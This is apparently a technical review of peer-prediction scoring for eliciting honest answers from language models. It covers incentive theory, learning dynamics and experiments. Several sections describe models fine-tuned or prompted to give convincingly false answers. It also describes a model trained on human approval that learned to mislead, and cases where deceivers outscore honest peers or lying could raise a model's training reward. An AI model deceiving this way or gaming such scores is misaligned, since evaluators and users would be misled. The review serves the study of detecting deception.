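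As other agents respond in the same way, the cut-off keeps falling until half of all reports are yes. In this model, that is the only equilibrium cut-off that conveys information. So an evaluator could not use these payments to make models approve only the best quarter of answers. This is consistent with Kong's theorem, which covers agents who garble a two-valued signal but not agents who move the cut-off between the two values.

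### Correcting for the peers' mistakes

Surrogate scoring rules achieve dominance differently. Liu and colleagues score each agent's stated probability against a peer's answer, then correct for how often that answer is wrong. If the peer's answer z misses a true yes with probability e⁺ and a true no with probability e⁻, and S(q, y) is an ordinary proper score for the forecast q when the truth is y, the agent earns

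[(1 − e⁻) S(q, yes) − e⁺ S(q, no)] / (1 − e⁺ − e⁻)

when z is yes. When z is no, the formula is the same with yes and no exchanged and e⁺ and e⁻ exchanged.

Suppose peers are wrong 20% of the time, whether the truth is yes or no, and an agent gives yes a probability q of 0.9. Under the quadratic rule 1 − (q − y)², where y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, an operator who knew the truth would give the agent 0.99 if it was yes and 0.19 if it was no. The corrected scores are 1.257 when the peer answers yes and −0.077 when it answers no. If the truth is yes, the agent's expected corrected score is 0.8 × 1.257 − 0.2 × 0.077 = 0.99, the same as if the operator had known the truth.

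The operator doesn't know the error rates, but can estimate them from how often one peer answers yes, how often two both do, and how often three all do. This gives three equations for three unknowns, the two error rates and how often the true answer is yes, but the equations have two solutions. For example, peers who are right 80% of the time when 60% of the true answers are yes produce the same pattern of reports as peers who are wrong 80% of the time when 40% are yes. To choose between the solutions, the operator must know whether the true answer is yes more than half the time.

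With that single bit of knowledge, the operator can reward honesty over flipping even when all the peers flip their answers, which the determinant payment cannot do. The operator finds error rates of 80% and corrects for them, so an honest agent still earns the most and a flipping one loses. More generally, honesty is strictly better than every other strategy whenever the peers' average report carries information about the truth, even if no peer is honest.

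The other requirements are more restrictive. The exact result assumes infinitely many tasks and agents, and with finite numbers the operator's estimates contain errors. The tasks must be alike, and each agent must use the same strategy on all of them. An earlier version of the work, *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018), called the guarantee "uniform" dominance for this reason.

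The agents' signals must also be independent of one another once the truth is fixed. Language models trained on similar text may well share misconceptions, which breaks this condition. If three models repeat the same myth, their agreement looks to the operator like independent evidence, and the correction may then penalise a model that correctly rejects it. The determinant payment does not need this condition to make honesty dominant.

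### Language models as each other's referees

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the determinant payment to language models that judge another model's answers. A *generator* answers questions, and several *discriminators* each decide whether an answer is correct. A discriminator's signal is its private verdict, and its report is the verdict it submits.

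The discriminators judge a batch of answers, and the operator pays each of them the sum of its determinant payments with all the others. An algorithm then shifts each discriminator's probabilities towards verdicts that would raise its payment, without changing the model's weights. The majority verdict stands in for the truth, so when the generator is told to answer correctly, it earns a reward if the majority judges its answer correct.

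Chen and colleagues make two different claims about honesty. They formally define *incentive compatibility* by comparing an agent's payoff from honesty with its payoff from any other report when all the others are honest, which is the equilibrium condition. In Lemma 1, they claim that with at least two discriminators and four tasks, honesty maximises an agent's expected payment "regardless of the strategies chosen by other agents". This is dominance, a stronger condition than equilibrium.

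The proof in their appendix follows Kong's and supports the stronger claim under the same assumptions. It shows that however the peer garbles its signal, the agent cannot gain by garbling its own. But honesty is only weakly dominant here too. The proof's claim that only a relabelling can match honesty is false when the peer's reports carry no information.

The incentive-compatibility condition also holds only on average, although Chen and colleagues write the inequality as if it applied to every combination of signals. In the example with four tasks, two honest agents each receive −1 in about 1.3% of rounds, and either could have received 0 by submitting yes on every task. Chen and colleagues also state that the payment is never negative, which is true only of its expected value.

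A bigger difficulty is that the assumptions may not fit the discriminators. Lemma 1 requires each discriminator to use one strategy on every task, which Chen and colleagues justify by saying that agents have no task-specific information to adapt to. But in their set-up, each discriminator reads the question and the answer, and the algorithm adjusts its verdict on each pair separately. Two discriminators could therefore arrive at Frongillo's script, giving fixed verdicts on particular questions regardless of whether the answers are correct. Honesty is not a best response to such a peer, so Lemma 1 doesn't establish that honesty is dominant across the strategies the algorithm can produce.

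The assumption that tasks are alike is also doubtful. Chen and colleagues say they enforce it by presenting the same subjects and problems in every round. That makes the rounds alike, but the proof requires the tasks within a round to be alike and independent. Repetition also gives the algorithm more opportunity to fit its verdicts to particular questions.

The equilibrium claim is better supported. Frongillo's result shows that a discriminator whose peers are honest cannot gain by basing its reports on all its verdicts in the batch. This still assumes that the tasks are alike and independent, and that a discriminator's yes or no contains everything it knows about what its peers will submit. A discriminator that is 60% sure of its verdict, or that recognises a question its peers tend to get wrong, knows more than its yes or no conveys and may gain by misreporting. Dominance alone would not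 prove the separate theorem that repeated updating leads the discriminators to the honest equilibrium.

Lemma 1 covers only the discriminators. The generator's reward depends on the majority verdict, so if most discriminators honestly believe the same mistake, the generator gets a higher reward by repeating it.

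## Whether training leads models to the honest equilibrium

Equilibrium proofs don't establish whether dishonest models would become honest, which depends on how the models learn. A developer trains a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make some answers more likely and others less likely.

### How a score becomes a reward

To train a model on peer-prediction scores, a developer has it answer many questions, scores the answers, and adjusts the weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more common. If honest answers score higher on average, training makes them more likely, even if the model doesn't represent the situation as a game with an equilibrium. The theorem's reasoning about probabilities explains which answers score highest, but the model doesn't have to carry out that reasoning.

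Qiu and colleagues say that training on the scores makes honest policies locally optimal. A *policy* is a model's rule for turning questions into answers, including any randomness. Local optimality means that a model with honest peers can't gain by moving slightly away from honesty, so this claim is also about staying honest.

Their main training experiment largely avoided the problem of several models learning at once. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers, and only one had instructions to deceive. The researchers then trained a model that they had fine-tuned to deceive on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, which restored most of its lost accuracy. This training was offline, meaning that the pairs were fixed in advance and nothing the model learned could change the scores. The experiment therefore tests whether a dishonest model becomes more honest when three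 quarters of the answers come from honest peers, not whether a group of dishonest models would become honest together.

### Models that have never met the score

An evaluator may also want to score models that nobody has trained this way. Some might know about the score and reason about how to raise it. Such a model would have to predict what the expert and the other participants will do, and its reasoning could lead it to a dishonest equilibrium as easily as to the honest one. Other models are *frozen*, meaning that their weights no longer change and they have never encountered the score. A frozen model gives the same answers whether the evaluator rewards honesty, agreement or nothing, so an equilibrium proof can't predict what it will do.

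The theorem compares what one participant would earn by being honest with what the same participant would earn by lying, whereas an evaluator who ranks frozen models compares different participants in the same run. With only two participants, as shown earlier, a liar can still tie with its honest partner. Qiu and colleagues recognise the difference and make both comparisons, calling the one within a single participant "counterfactual".

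Since the theory doesn't cover frozen models, the researchers point out that training on the score barely affected an ordinary Llama model. This suggests to them that ordinary models already behave much as the reward encourages. They may be right, but training also changes little when the reward is too weak or noisy to learn from. The questions were also mostly academic, and an ordinary model has little reason to deceive on those. When the score is used to measure a frozen model rather than train it, an evaluator can find out whether honest answers score higher only by testing the score on models whose honesty is already known.

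### Basins of attraction

When models do learn from the score, the outcome can depend on their initial strategies. For example, a large population of product raters might be paid under Miller and colleagues' original scheme, with each rater's payment depending on the report of a randomly chosen peer. Some raters report honestly, and the rest always submit h.

| Share of raters who are honest | Honest raters earn | Raters who always submit h earn | The honest share then |
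|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.536 | −0.498 | Falls |
| 75% | −0.584 | −0.577 | Falls |
| 85% | −0.603 | −0.609 | Rises |

Suppose raters gradually switch to whichever strategy earns more, honesty or always submitting h. The two earn the same when about 80% of raters are honest. Above that, the honest share grows until everyone is honest, and below it, the share shrinks to zero. Both strategies are strict equilibria here, but honesty's *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points from which learning leads to it, covers only about a fifth of the range.

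Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which subtracts a point for matching a peer on an unrelated question, always submitting h earns zero, while an honest rater earns 0.08 × p if a share p of the raters is honest. Honesty's basin therefore contains every population with any honest raters. Progress may be slow at first, though. If each strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average, going from 1% to 50% honest takes about 18 times as long as going from 50% to 99%.

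Qiu and colleagues found signs of a similar boundary among language models. With four Llama participants and Mistral-7B as the expert, honest participants scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, but deceptive ones scored higher when two or three were. Training models on the highest-scoring answers from groups with two or three deceptive participants would probably teach them to deceive. The boundary depends on the expert. With the much smaller SmolLM-360M, a participant scored higher on average by being honest than by switching to deception, even when most of the others were deceptive.

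### Simulated populations

*Measuring Performance of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics* (Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, 2016) estimates the size of honesty's basin under several payment rules. *Replicator dynamics* is the growth rule just described, which biologists first used to model evolution. It also approximates how an individual learns by gradually favouring strategies that have paid well.

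To get realistic signals, they used 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses had given each other. From these they built a probability model for each of 104 questions, which had two to five possible grades. For each question and payment rule, they started populations from 100 random mixtures of strategies and counted how many became entirely honest. Besides honesty, the strategies included always giving the same grade, grading one step too high or too low, and merging neighbouring grades.

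| Payment rule | What it rewards | Honesty's basin |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | Matching a peer | Small |
| Miller and colleagues' original payments | Forecasting a peer's report | Small |
| Logarithmic peer truth serum | Giving an answer that is more common among peers on the same task than in general | Large with unlimited peers, much smaller with three |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, extended to more grades | Matching on the same task more than on different tasks | Small to large, depending on the question |
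| Correlated agreement | The same, but any two grades that tend to occur together count as a match | Large |

Correlated agreement did well partly because of how the researchers handled ties. In one of their test cases, merging the two lowest grades earned exactly the same reward as honesty. The researchers had added a tiny penalty for every lie that uses the signal, reasoning that honesty takes less thought, and this penalty broke the tie in favour of honesty. A language model may not favour honesty in a tie. The researchers also left out relabellings, which they considered unnatural.

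A list of equilibria can mislead. Jurca and Faltings designed another payment rule so that everyone giving the same answer was not an equilibrium, but in the simulations populations still moved toward mixtures very close to unanimity. Shnayder and colleagues tested this rule only on questions with two answers, the case for which Jurca and Faltings had defined it.

The problem with the peer truth serum could affect other schemes that use logarithms. With only three peers, the share who agree with an agent is a noisy estimate, and noise lowers the average of its logarithm. Peers who always agree avoid this loss because their share doesn't vary. Under Qiu and colleagues' formula, errors by the expert can also lower honest agents' scores. If the expert overreacts to a report of h, forecasting 0.81 for the target instead of 0.71, but is otherwise correct, honest product raters average −0.003 instead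 of +0.015. They would do better to give the same answer every time, which earns zero once the expert has learned to expect it.

In these simulations, every signal is one of the permitted grades. Frongillo and colleagues show that when impressions are continuous, honesty can have no basin of attraction. In their example, impressions vary around zero, and the evaluator asks for h whenever an impression exceeds 0.1. Under output agreement, a rater with an impression of 0.11 thinks that a peer has only a 48% chance of exceeding 0.1, so she does better to submit l. As raters near the cut-off do this, the cut-off rises, perhaps to 0.13, and the process repeats until everyone submits l. A cut-off of exactly zero is an equilibrium, but any small deviation from it grows until all raters submit the same grade. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payments, like the determinant payment, can keep an informative cut-off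 stable, though often only one.

### Which learning rules lead to honesty

A common standard for learning algorithms is *no regret*. A learner has no regret if, in the long run, its average reward is about as high as any single fixed strategy would have earned against the same reports from its peers. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) prove in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* that, for any payment rule that uses reports from a fixed number of recent rounds, some no-regret algorithms never settle on honesty. In their counterexample, two agents follow a prearranged sequence of reports unrelated to their signals, and neither would have done better with any fixed strategy.

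Their positive result covers two agents with yes-or-no signals that tend to agree. The payments follow Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, with the previous task as the unrelated question. An agent can report its signal honestly, reverse it, always say yes, or always say no. It keeps a running total of what each option would have earned and favours the options with higher totals. Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on how the agents use these totals, both end up honest or both end up reversing their signals.

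Always saying yes can't build up a lead. It gains a point whenever the peer's current report is yes and loses one whenever the peer's previous report was yes, so the gains and losses cancel and the total stays between −1 and 1. The totals for honesty and reversal always add up to zero. If one agent favours honesty and the other favours reversal, both tend to lose points, so their leads shrink. Eventually the same option leads for both agents by chance, and from then on each agent tends to increase the other's lead.

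Sergey Alexeev found an error in the version of the theorem presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022. The revised theorem adds the condition that, as one option's total grows relative to the others, the chance of choosing any other option must fall quickly enough. Without this condition, the agents still become ever more likely to use the same informative option, but they may never stop making occasional exceptions. One standard rule that meets the condition makes an option's probability proportional to the exponential of its total. Feng and colleagues now state that the paper's simulations don't verify the theorem, because the simulation code generated signals that violated one of its assumptions.

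This is good evidence that learning agents can reach informative reports without starting near them. But a language model learning to write long answers has far more than four options, and its developer usually sees scores only for the answers it gave. Feng and colleagues leave open whether any scheme guarantees convergence for signals with more than two values. Their payments also don't favour honesty over consistently reporting the opposite, though a language model's existing tendencies might.

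### A theorem that starts from honesty

In Peer Elicitation Games, discriminators learn from determinant payments. Chen and colleagues first argue that these discriminators have no regret, which they acknowledge doesn't imply convergence to the best policy. They then state a theorem that the discriminators' policies converge to "the unique Nash equilibrium", which they describe as truthful, if the algorithm's step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

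Besides honest reporting, the game has equilibria in which models relabel their verdicts or always give the same one. The equilibrium can be unique only if something keeps the policies away from the others. Chen and colleagues do this by confining every policy to a small neighbourhood of a *reference policy*. Their example is a truthful reporting strategy, and they suggest starting from a fine-tuned model that already follows it.

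The theorem therefore assumes that the discriminators are close to honest at the start. A discriminator that starts close to honesty and isn't allowed to move far will stay close to honesty whatever the payments are, so the theorem can add only that the payments close the remaining gap. The argument also isn't specific to honesty. If the reference policy reversed every verdict, the same reasoning would show that the discriminators converge to reversal. A theorem like this could reassure a developer who has good reason to believe that the models are honest and wants to know whether more training would corrupt them, but it can't help a developer who doubts that they are honest.

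The proof has a gap even within the neighbourhood. It assumes a condition on the payments that can hold only if each further step towards honesty gains less than the one before, but under the determinant payment each step gains more. In the earlier example with an honest peer, a discriminator earns 0.032 if it flips a fifth of its reports at random, 0.058 if it flips a tenth, and 0.090 if it flips none, so the first step gains 0.026 and the second gains 0.032.

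The conclusion may still hold where the proof fails. If each discriminator had to use the same strategy on every task, and its peer's reports were informative, then from any strategy that leaned even slightly towards honesty, its payment would rise steadily as it became more honest. Training would therefore not have to start near the honest equilibrium.

But the algorithm adjusts the probabilities for each question separately. Suppose a batch contains two questions. One discriminator submits "correct" with probability p₁ on the first and p₂ on the second, and its peer does so with probabilities q₁ and q₂. The expected determinant for the batch is

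(p₁ − p₂) × (q₁ − q₂).

If both discriminators lean towards "correct" on the first question and "incorrect" on the second, and their leanings also match in the other batch, both earn more by becoming more certain. The payments strengthen whatever pattern of verdicts the two already share, which is useful if the pattern is mostly right and harmful if it comes from a common misconception. The paper's algorithm has no step that enforces the neighbourhood. The experiments used standard released models as discriminators, so the results depended on how good those models' initial verdicts were.

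### When only the ranking counts

In the results so far, honesty has the highest expected score. This makes it the best strategy only for an agent whose utility is linear in the score, meaning that it values every additional point equally. Ordinary reinforcement learning fits this assumption because it trains a model to increase its average reward.

Qiu and colleagues instead used *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. Training makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was in the starting model. For each question, the researchers sorted the participants' answers by score and paired the highest with the lowest. The size of the gap between their scores does not affect which answer training favours.

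This can reverse the incentive. Suppose three product raters submit reports, and Qiu and colleagues' formula determines the best and worst. Whenever the three disagree, the majority's answer scores highest and the lone dissenter's scores lowest. A rater who had a bad experience, and whose peers are honest, then faces these prospects:

| She submits | Her answer is the preferred one | Her answer is the rejected one |
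|---|---|---|
| l (honest) | 44% | 31% |
| h (a lie) | 44% | 24% |

Lying lowers her expected score, but it also makes her answer less likely to be the rejected one. With four raters, as in the main training experiment, honesty does better in this example, because the rarer answer wins when the raters split evenly. Training on the best and worst answers may or may not favour honesty, depending on details that the equilibrium theorem doesn't cover, so the support for this kind of training has to come from experiments.

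### Honesty for any increasing utility

In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) propose a stronger guarantee for agents whose utility isn't linear in their score, such as a worker who receives a bonus only if her score passes a threshold. Honesty is *stochastically dominant* if, for every threshold, an agent with honest peers is at least as likely to reach it by being honest as by doing anything else. Any agent that prefers higher scores then has no reason to lie, however much it values each point.

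Qiu and colleagues' formula fails this test for the product raters, even with a perfect expert.

| Rater's strategy, with honest peers | Chance of +0.28 | Chance of +0.09 | Chance of −0.19 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 16% | 46% | 38% | +0.015 |
| Always submit h | 0% | 65% | 35% | −0.009 |
| Always submit l | 35% | 0% | 65% | −0.027 |

Honest reporting gives the highest average score. But a rater who only wants to avoid a negative score should always submit h, and one who only cares about getting the top score should always submit l.

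Zhang and colleagues find that no existing scheme passes the test without strong assumptions. Output agreement passes only if a rater's own signal is always the most likely signal for a peer, which isn't true of a rater with a bad experience. Under correlated agreement with two questions, an honest agent sometimes gets the lowest possible score, but an agent that always gives the same answer never does. The same is true of the determinant payment. Zhang and colleagues think schemes based on mutual information are unlikely to pass, because complicated scores give a liar more ways to score highly.

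A lottery can fix any scheme whose scores have an upper and a lower limit. The operator converts the score into a probability and awards a prize with that probability. Because there are only two outcomes, any agent that wants the prize will want the highest chance of winning it, which comes from the strategy with the best average score. In the table's example, honesty would win 44% of the time, always submitting h 39%, and always submitting l 35%. Miller and colleagues had already suggested lotteries for raters who dislike risk. Logarithmic scores have no lower limit in general, so the operator would first have to keep the expert's probabilities away from zero.

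The lottery makes the score much less informative. Zhang and colleagues measure *sensitivity*, which is how much the average score responds to an agent's effort relative to the random variation in the score. For output agreement over 100 questions, replacing the score with a single lottery cuts sensitivity to a tenth. Holding a separate lottery for each group of questions and averaging the results recovers part of the lost sensitivity.

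| Scheme | When honesty is stochastically dominant | Needs lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | Each signal makes the same signal the most likely one for a peer | No |
| Enforced agreement | There are two possible signals, and they are positively correlated | No |
| Peer truth serum | A peer is most likely to have a given signal when the agent has it too | Yes |
| Correlated agreement | Always, if the operator knows how the signals are related | Yes |

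Enforced agreement is Zhang and colleagues' own scheme. The operator decides in advance how many times each answer should appear. If the target is five of each and an agent submits seven yeses and three noes, the operator changes two randomly chosen yeses to no, then pays for agreement with a peer. The agent can't gain by overusing the more common answer, because the operator will change the surplus. In tests based on two real sets of labels, when there were two possible answers, this was usually the most sensitive of the schemes with the guarantee. The guarantee fails with three or more answers, and the scheme has no obvious version for free text.

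Even a stochastically dominant score wouldn't guarantee honesty when a developer trains on the best and worst answers. Such a score makes honesty the best strategy for an agent that cares only about its own score. But whether an answer ranks best or worst also depends on the other participants' scores, which a participant can lower by being harder to predict.

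## What experiments with language models have tested

The proofs don't cover frozen models or training on pairs of answers, so the case for using peer prediction on real language models depends largely on experiments. Most of these test whether honest answers score higher than deceptive ones. Only a few directly address the equilibrium claim, which concerns what a participant gains by lying while the others are honest.

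### Restoring accuracy after deceptive training

Qiu and colleagues assembled 37,079 questions from existing tests, covering 85 subjects including school mathematics, law and medicine. They rephrased every question to require a free-form answer and used the answer keys only to measure accuracy.

The researchers first made a model deceptive by fine-tuning it on 50,000 false answers for 2,000, 5,000 or 7,000 steps. They then tried to reverse this with the 120,000 answer pairs described earlier, chosen by scores from SmolLM-135M.

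| Steps of deceptive training | Original accuracy | After deceptive training | After 6,400 steps of recovery | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50.8% | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 50.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 50.8% | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

The recovery values are printed on the paper's graph and appear to come from the peer-prediction runs. The claim in the abstract that training recovers "most" of the drop is only just true. Accuracy barely changed after 3,200 steps, so more training on the same pairs would probably not have recovered the rest.

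When the researchers replaced the peer-prediction scores with grades from an LLM-as-a-judge, accuracy recovered less than with peer prediction, whether the judge was SmolLM-135M or the much larger Mistral-7B. Since the judges graded the same kind of answers, exposure to honest answers alone can't explain peer prediction's advantage. The grading format might explain some of it. The judges gave whole numbers from 1 to 10, which will often produce ties among four answers, while log-probabilities almost never tie.

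Scores computed with a different expert, Qwen2.5-0.5B, were also higher for models trained on peer prediction and lower for a deceptively trained one, so the improvement wasn't specific to the expert that had selected the pairs.

Qiu and colleagues take the recovery as a sign that peer prediction withstands optimization pressure, but the experiment applied little of it because the pairs never changed. The result does show that a very weak expert can pick out useful training examples when three of the four participants are honest.

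### Detecting deception across model sizes

In the next set of experiments, all the participants in a group were copies of one model, either Gemma2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma2-27B. Some were prompted to give informative answers, and others to give false but extremely convincing ones. A further prompt removed any caveats or admissions of falsehood. The experts had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters.

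The researchers used logistic regression to measure how well the scores revealed deception. The regression uses an answer's score to estimate the probability that the answer is honest, and fitting it requires answers already labelled honest or deceptive. The results therefore describe how much information about honesty the scores contain, but an evaluator without labels might use that information less well.

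LLM-as-a-judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, presumably because the judge gave higher grades to convincing falsehoods. Peer prediction worked better as the expert became smaller relative to the participants, and with the 135M expert it outperformed a 7B judge. The paper also reports success at size ratios above 100, but the design includes only one such pairing, the 27B participants with the 135M expert, at a ratio of 200. The next largest ratio is 75.

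Qiu and colleagues explain the trend with a courtroom analogy. The expert is a juror who must predict what a defendant will say, and the source is an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, so the informant's testimony makes little difference. A weaker juror relies more on the informant, so the juror's predictions improve a lot with honest testimony and get much worse with false testimony. This widens the gap between the scores for honest and false testimony, which makes a lying informant easier to spot.

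This fits the scoring formula, which rewards the source only for information the expert couldn't already predict. The formula also implies that as the expert becomes more capable, its scores should carry less information about honesty. Some scores favour the worse answer, which the formula does not explain.

To check whether the method simply rewards answers that resemble the majority's, the researchers tested it with three honest and three deceptive participants drawn from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. Honest answers were therefore not in the majority and did not all come from the same model. Smaller experts still did better. The researchers found the same trend with MisleadLM, a model that other researchers had trained on human approval and that had learned to mislead people without being instructed to. Giving the judges up to six graded examples did not change the comparison much.

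Scores predicted honesty better with 16 participants than with 2. Qiu and colleagues say this validates their theorem about large groups, but averaging over more comparisons reduces noise whether or not the theorem holds.

Combining several experts also improved on the best single one, provided the smaller experts were given more weight. The best results came from weighting each expert in inverse proportion to its size, which gives a 135M model about 52 times the weight of a 7B model. With other weights, adding experts could make results worse. The theorem assumes equal weights.

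All the deceivers in these experiments were trying, or had learned, to mislead a reader rather than to raise their peer-prediction score. The experiments therefore don't test how the score performs against deceivers that try to raise it.

### Where the scores do less well

The results in the paper's appendix are more mixed. In one test, an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered each question. The honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pairing of expert and participants. The table below is an excerpt from the appendix.

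| Expert | Mistral-7B participants | Qwen2.5-7B participants | Qwen2.5-3B participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 53% | 67% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 70% | 44% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | 77% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 80% | 76% |

The smallest experts here are reliably good, but size doesn't explain how the others performed. Two experts with 7 billion parameters scored 53% and 77% on the same participants. The 3B expert favoured the deceiver among participants more than twice its size, although the courtroom analogy suggests honesty should have a clear advantage there.

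The table is also hard to link to the theory, under which two participants always tie. The honest copy's wins must therefore come from inconsistencies in the expert's forecasts or from the erroneous self-pairings. The worked example in the paper's diagram includes self-pairings, and one participant gets 24.3 of its 33.8 points from them. If the experiments followed the diagram, self-pairings made up half of the rounds in every test with two participants.

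Another experiment tested whether correct answers received higher scores. The participants were four models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness.

| Size of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | LLM-as-a-judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

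With a 7B expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. This may be because a capable expert that reads a correct answer predicts that the target will also be correct, so the source loses points when a weaker target gets the question wrong. An evaluator with a 7B model would have done better to use it as a judge, at least for participants of this size.

Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to a statistical artifact, arguing that a continuous score correlates weakly with a yes-or-no label even when the score separates right from wrong answers perfectly. This is not true for ordinary distributions. If the scores followed a bell curve, half the answers were correct, and every correct answer outscored every wrong one, the correlation would be about 0.80. Extreme outliers could reduce it but would not normally make it negative.

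Averaging over many questions gives stronger results. In a test with Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and Mistral-7B as the expert, the larger models tended to score higher. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.50 overall but varied greatly across subjects.

| Subject area | Correlation between average score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
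| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

Each data point behind these correlations is one model's result in one subject. The correlations therefore partly reflect that a 405B model is both more accurate and higher-scoring than an 8B one, which an evaluator could discover without peer prediction. The researchers also made a more useful comparison between pairs of models, in which a larger lead in score tended to accompany a larger lead in accuracy.

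They suggest that deception is easier to detect in science and mathematics because models disagree less in their prior beliefs about those subjects. The kind of mistake may also matter. A calculation can go wrong in many ways, so one model's error is little help in predicting what another model will write. A popular misconception about history is much more predictable, and a model that repeats it may help the expert more than a model that corrects it.

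### Deceptive majorities and the gain from switching

Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of deceivers in a group of four. With Mistral-7B as the expert, the deceivers did better than the honest members once they made up half the group.

In the even split, each participant has one peer of its own kind and two of the other, so the deceivers' advantage can't come from outnumbering the honest participants. Their falsehoods must have been easier for this expert to predict from one another, perhaps because copies of one model with the same prompt invent similar ones.

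SmolLM-360M, a much smaller expert, favoured honest participants when there were one or two deceivers. When there were three, the results were mixed. The main text says the expert can still detect a deceptive majority, but the caption to the relevant figure says the curves for that case disagree.

These results compare different participants in the same run. Testing the equilibrium claim requires comparing one participant's score for honesty with the score it would get for lying while the other participants' answers stay fixed.

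With SmolLM-360M as the expert, the counterfactual comparison favoured honesty on average whether the group contained one, two or three deceivers. The case with one deceiver matches the situation in the theorem, because all of its peers are honest. It is the paper's most direct evidence that a lone deceiver lowers its own score by lying when the expert is a real language model. The cases with two or three deceivers go beyond the theorem and suggest that, at least with this expert, honesty can earn a higher score even when some peers are also deceptive.

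The evidence is still narrow. Honesty is an equilibrium only if no alternative scores higher, but the researchers tested only one alternative, the answer a model gives when told to be convincingly false. They didn't test leaving out an awkward fact, copying the likely style of the target, or giving the most popular answer in place of the model's own. An average over subjects can also hide subjects in which lying scores higher, and the correlations for general knowledge make that a real possibility. A stronger test would generate many different answers to each question, score them all against honest peers, and measure how often the highest-scoring answer was honest.

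### Benchmark gains from Peer Elicitation Games

Chen and colleagues' Peer Elicitation Games come closer to testing models that learn from payments. Three discriminators, each with about 7 billion parameters, judged answers in batches of eight tasks and adjusted their verdicts over ten rounds in response to the determinant payments. One discriminator was a Qwen2.5 model and the other two were DeepSeek models, one of them built on Qwen. The questions came from ARC (two sets of school science questions), MMLU (a broad collection of exams) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

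| Test | Best discriminator alone, before | Majority vote, before | Strongest rival method | Majority vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.4% | 84.2% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.9% | 70.7% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 62.7% | 50.8% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 17.4% | 9.2% | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The gains over the starting majority are large, and an evaluator could get them without an answer key. Much of the improvement came from the weaker discriminators catching up with the strongest. On ARC-Challenge, the DeepSeek models rose from 57% and 60% to 86%, while the Qwen model rose only from 83% to 85%. The final majority beat the best discriminator on its own by 1 to 8 percentage points. On GPQA, even the improved result is below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions.

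Chen and colleagues' commentary is misleading in places. In their table, the Qwen model starts as the strongest on three of the four tests and finishes as the weakest on the same three, but they describe it as the weakest at the start and the most accurate at the end. They also compare their results with those of much older and larger models, such as LLaMA-65B, which scored 56% on ARC-Challenge. The Qwen model scored 83% on that test before the game began.

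The experiment measures accuracy, and accuracy figures alone can't show whether the discriminators became more honest. The payments give a discriminator an incentive to change the verdict it submits, but no new evidence about the question. A model whose accuracy rises from 57% to 86% has changed its verdict on many questions. If its initial verdicts were its signals, it became more accurate by reporting those signals less honestly. Chen and colleagues instead suggest that the game brings out knowledge the models already had, in which case the later verdicts could be the honest ones.

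The experiment also did not include a deceptive discriminator or a version of the same algorithm that rewarded plain agreement. Without the latter, there is no way to tell whether the determinant-based reward, which the honesty proof concerns, did better than a simpler rule that would also have brought the three models into closer agreement.

### Scoring text by mutual information

In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) tested scores from the same family on ten document tasks, including translation, summarization and peer review. For each task, about 30 differently prompted agents responded to the same source text. Some were faithful, some were faithful but wrote in an unusual style, some were lazy and some were deliberately misleading.

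The method asks a language model whether two responses come from the same source. The score is the share of same-source pairs the model recognises, plus the share of different-source pairs it rejects, minus one. This gives a lower bound on total variation mutual information, which has an upper limit, unlike the logarithmic form. GPT-4o-mini answered these questions and also served as the LLM judge.

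The table compares the methods in two ways. *Effect size* is the gap between the average scores of good-faith and problematic agents, measured in standard deviations. The last column gives the probability that a pair of faithful responses outscores a pair containing a problematic one after the researchers altered the surface of the text in one of four ways. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

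| Method | Average effect size | Tasks with an effect size above 0.5 | Separation after surface changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-source question | 5.3 | 10 of 10 | 0.71–0.76 |
| Mutual information from log-probabilities | 2.0 | 10 of 10 | 0.55–0.62 |
| Lu and colleagues' method | 2.4 | 10 of 10 | 0.56–0.61 |
| Judge with a reference | 3.5 | 9 of 10 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Judge without a reference | 0.3 | 4 of 10 | 0.46–0.51 |

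The same model was thus poor at judging quality without a reference but good at recognising shared information. In peer review, the judge without a reference preferred the problematic reviews. The same-source method also did poorly on peer review, where it separated individual pairs with a probability of only 0.54. The judge with a reference had the larger effect size on two tasks, and still did when the researchers repeated those tasks with Llama-3.3-70B.

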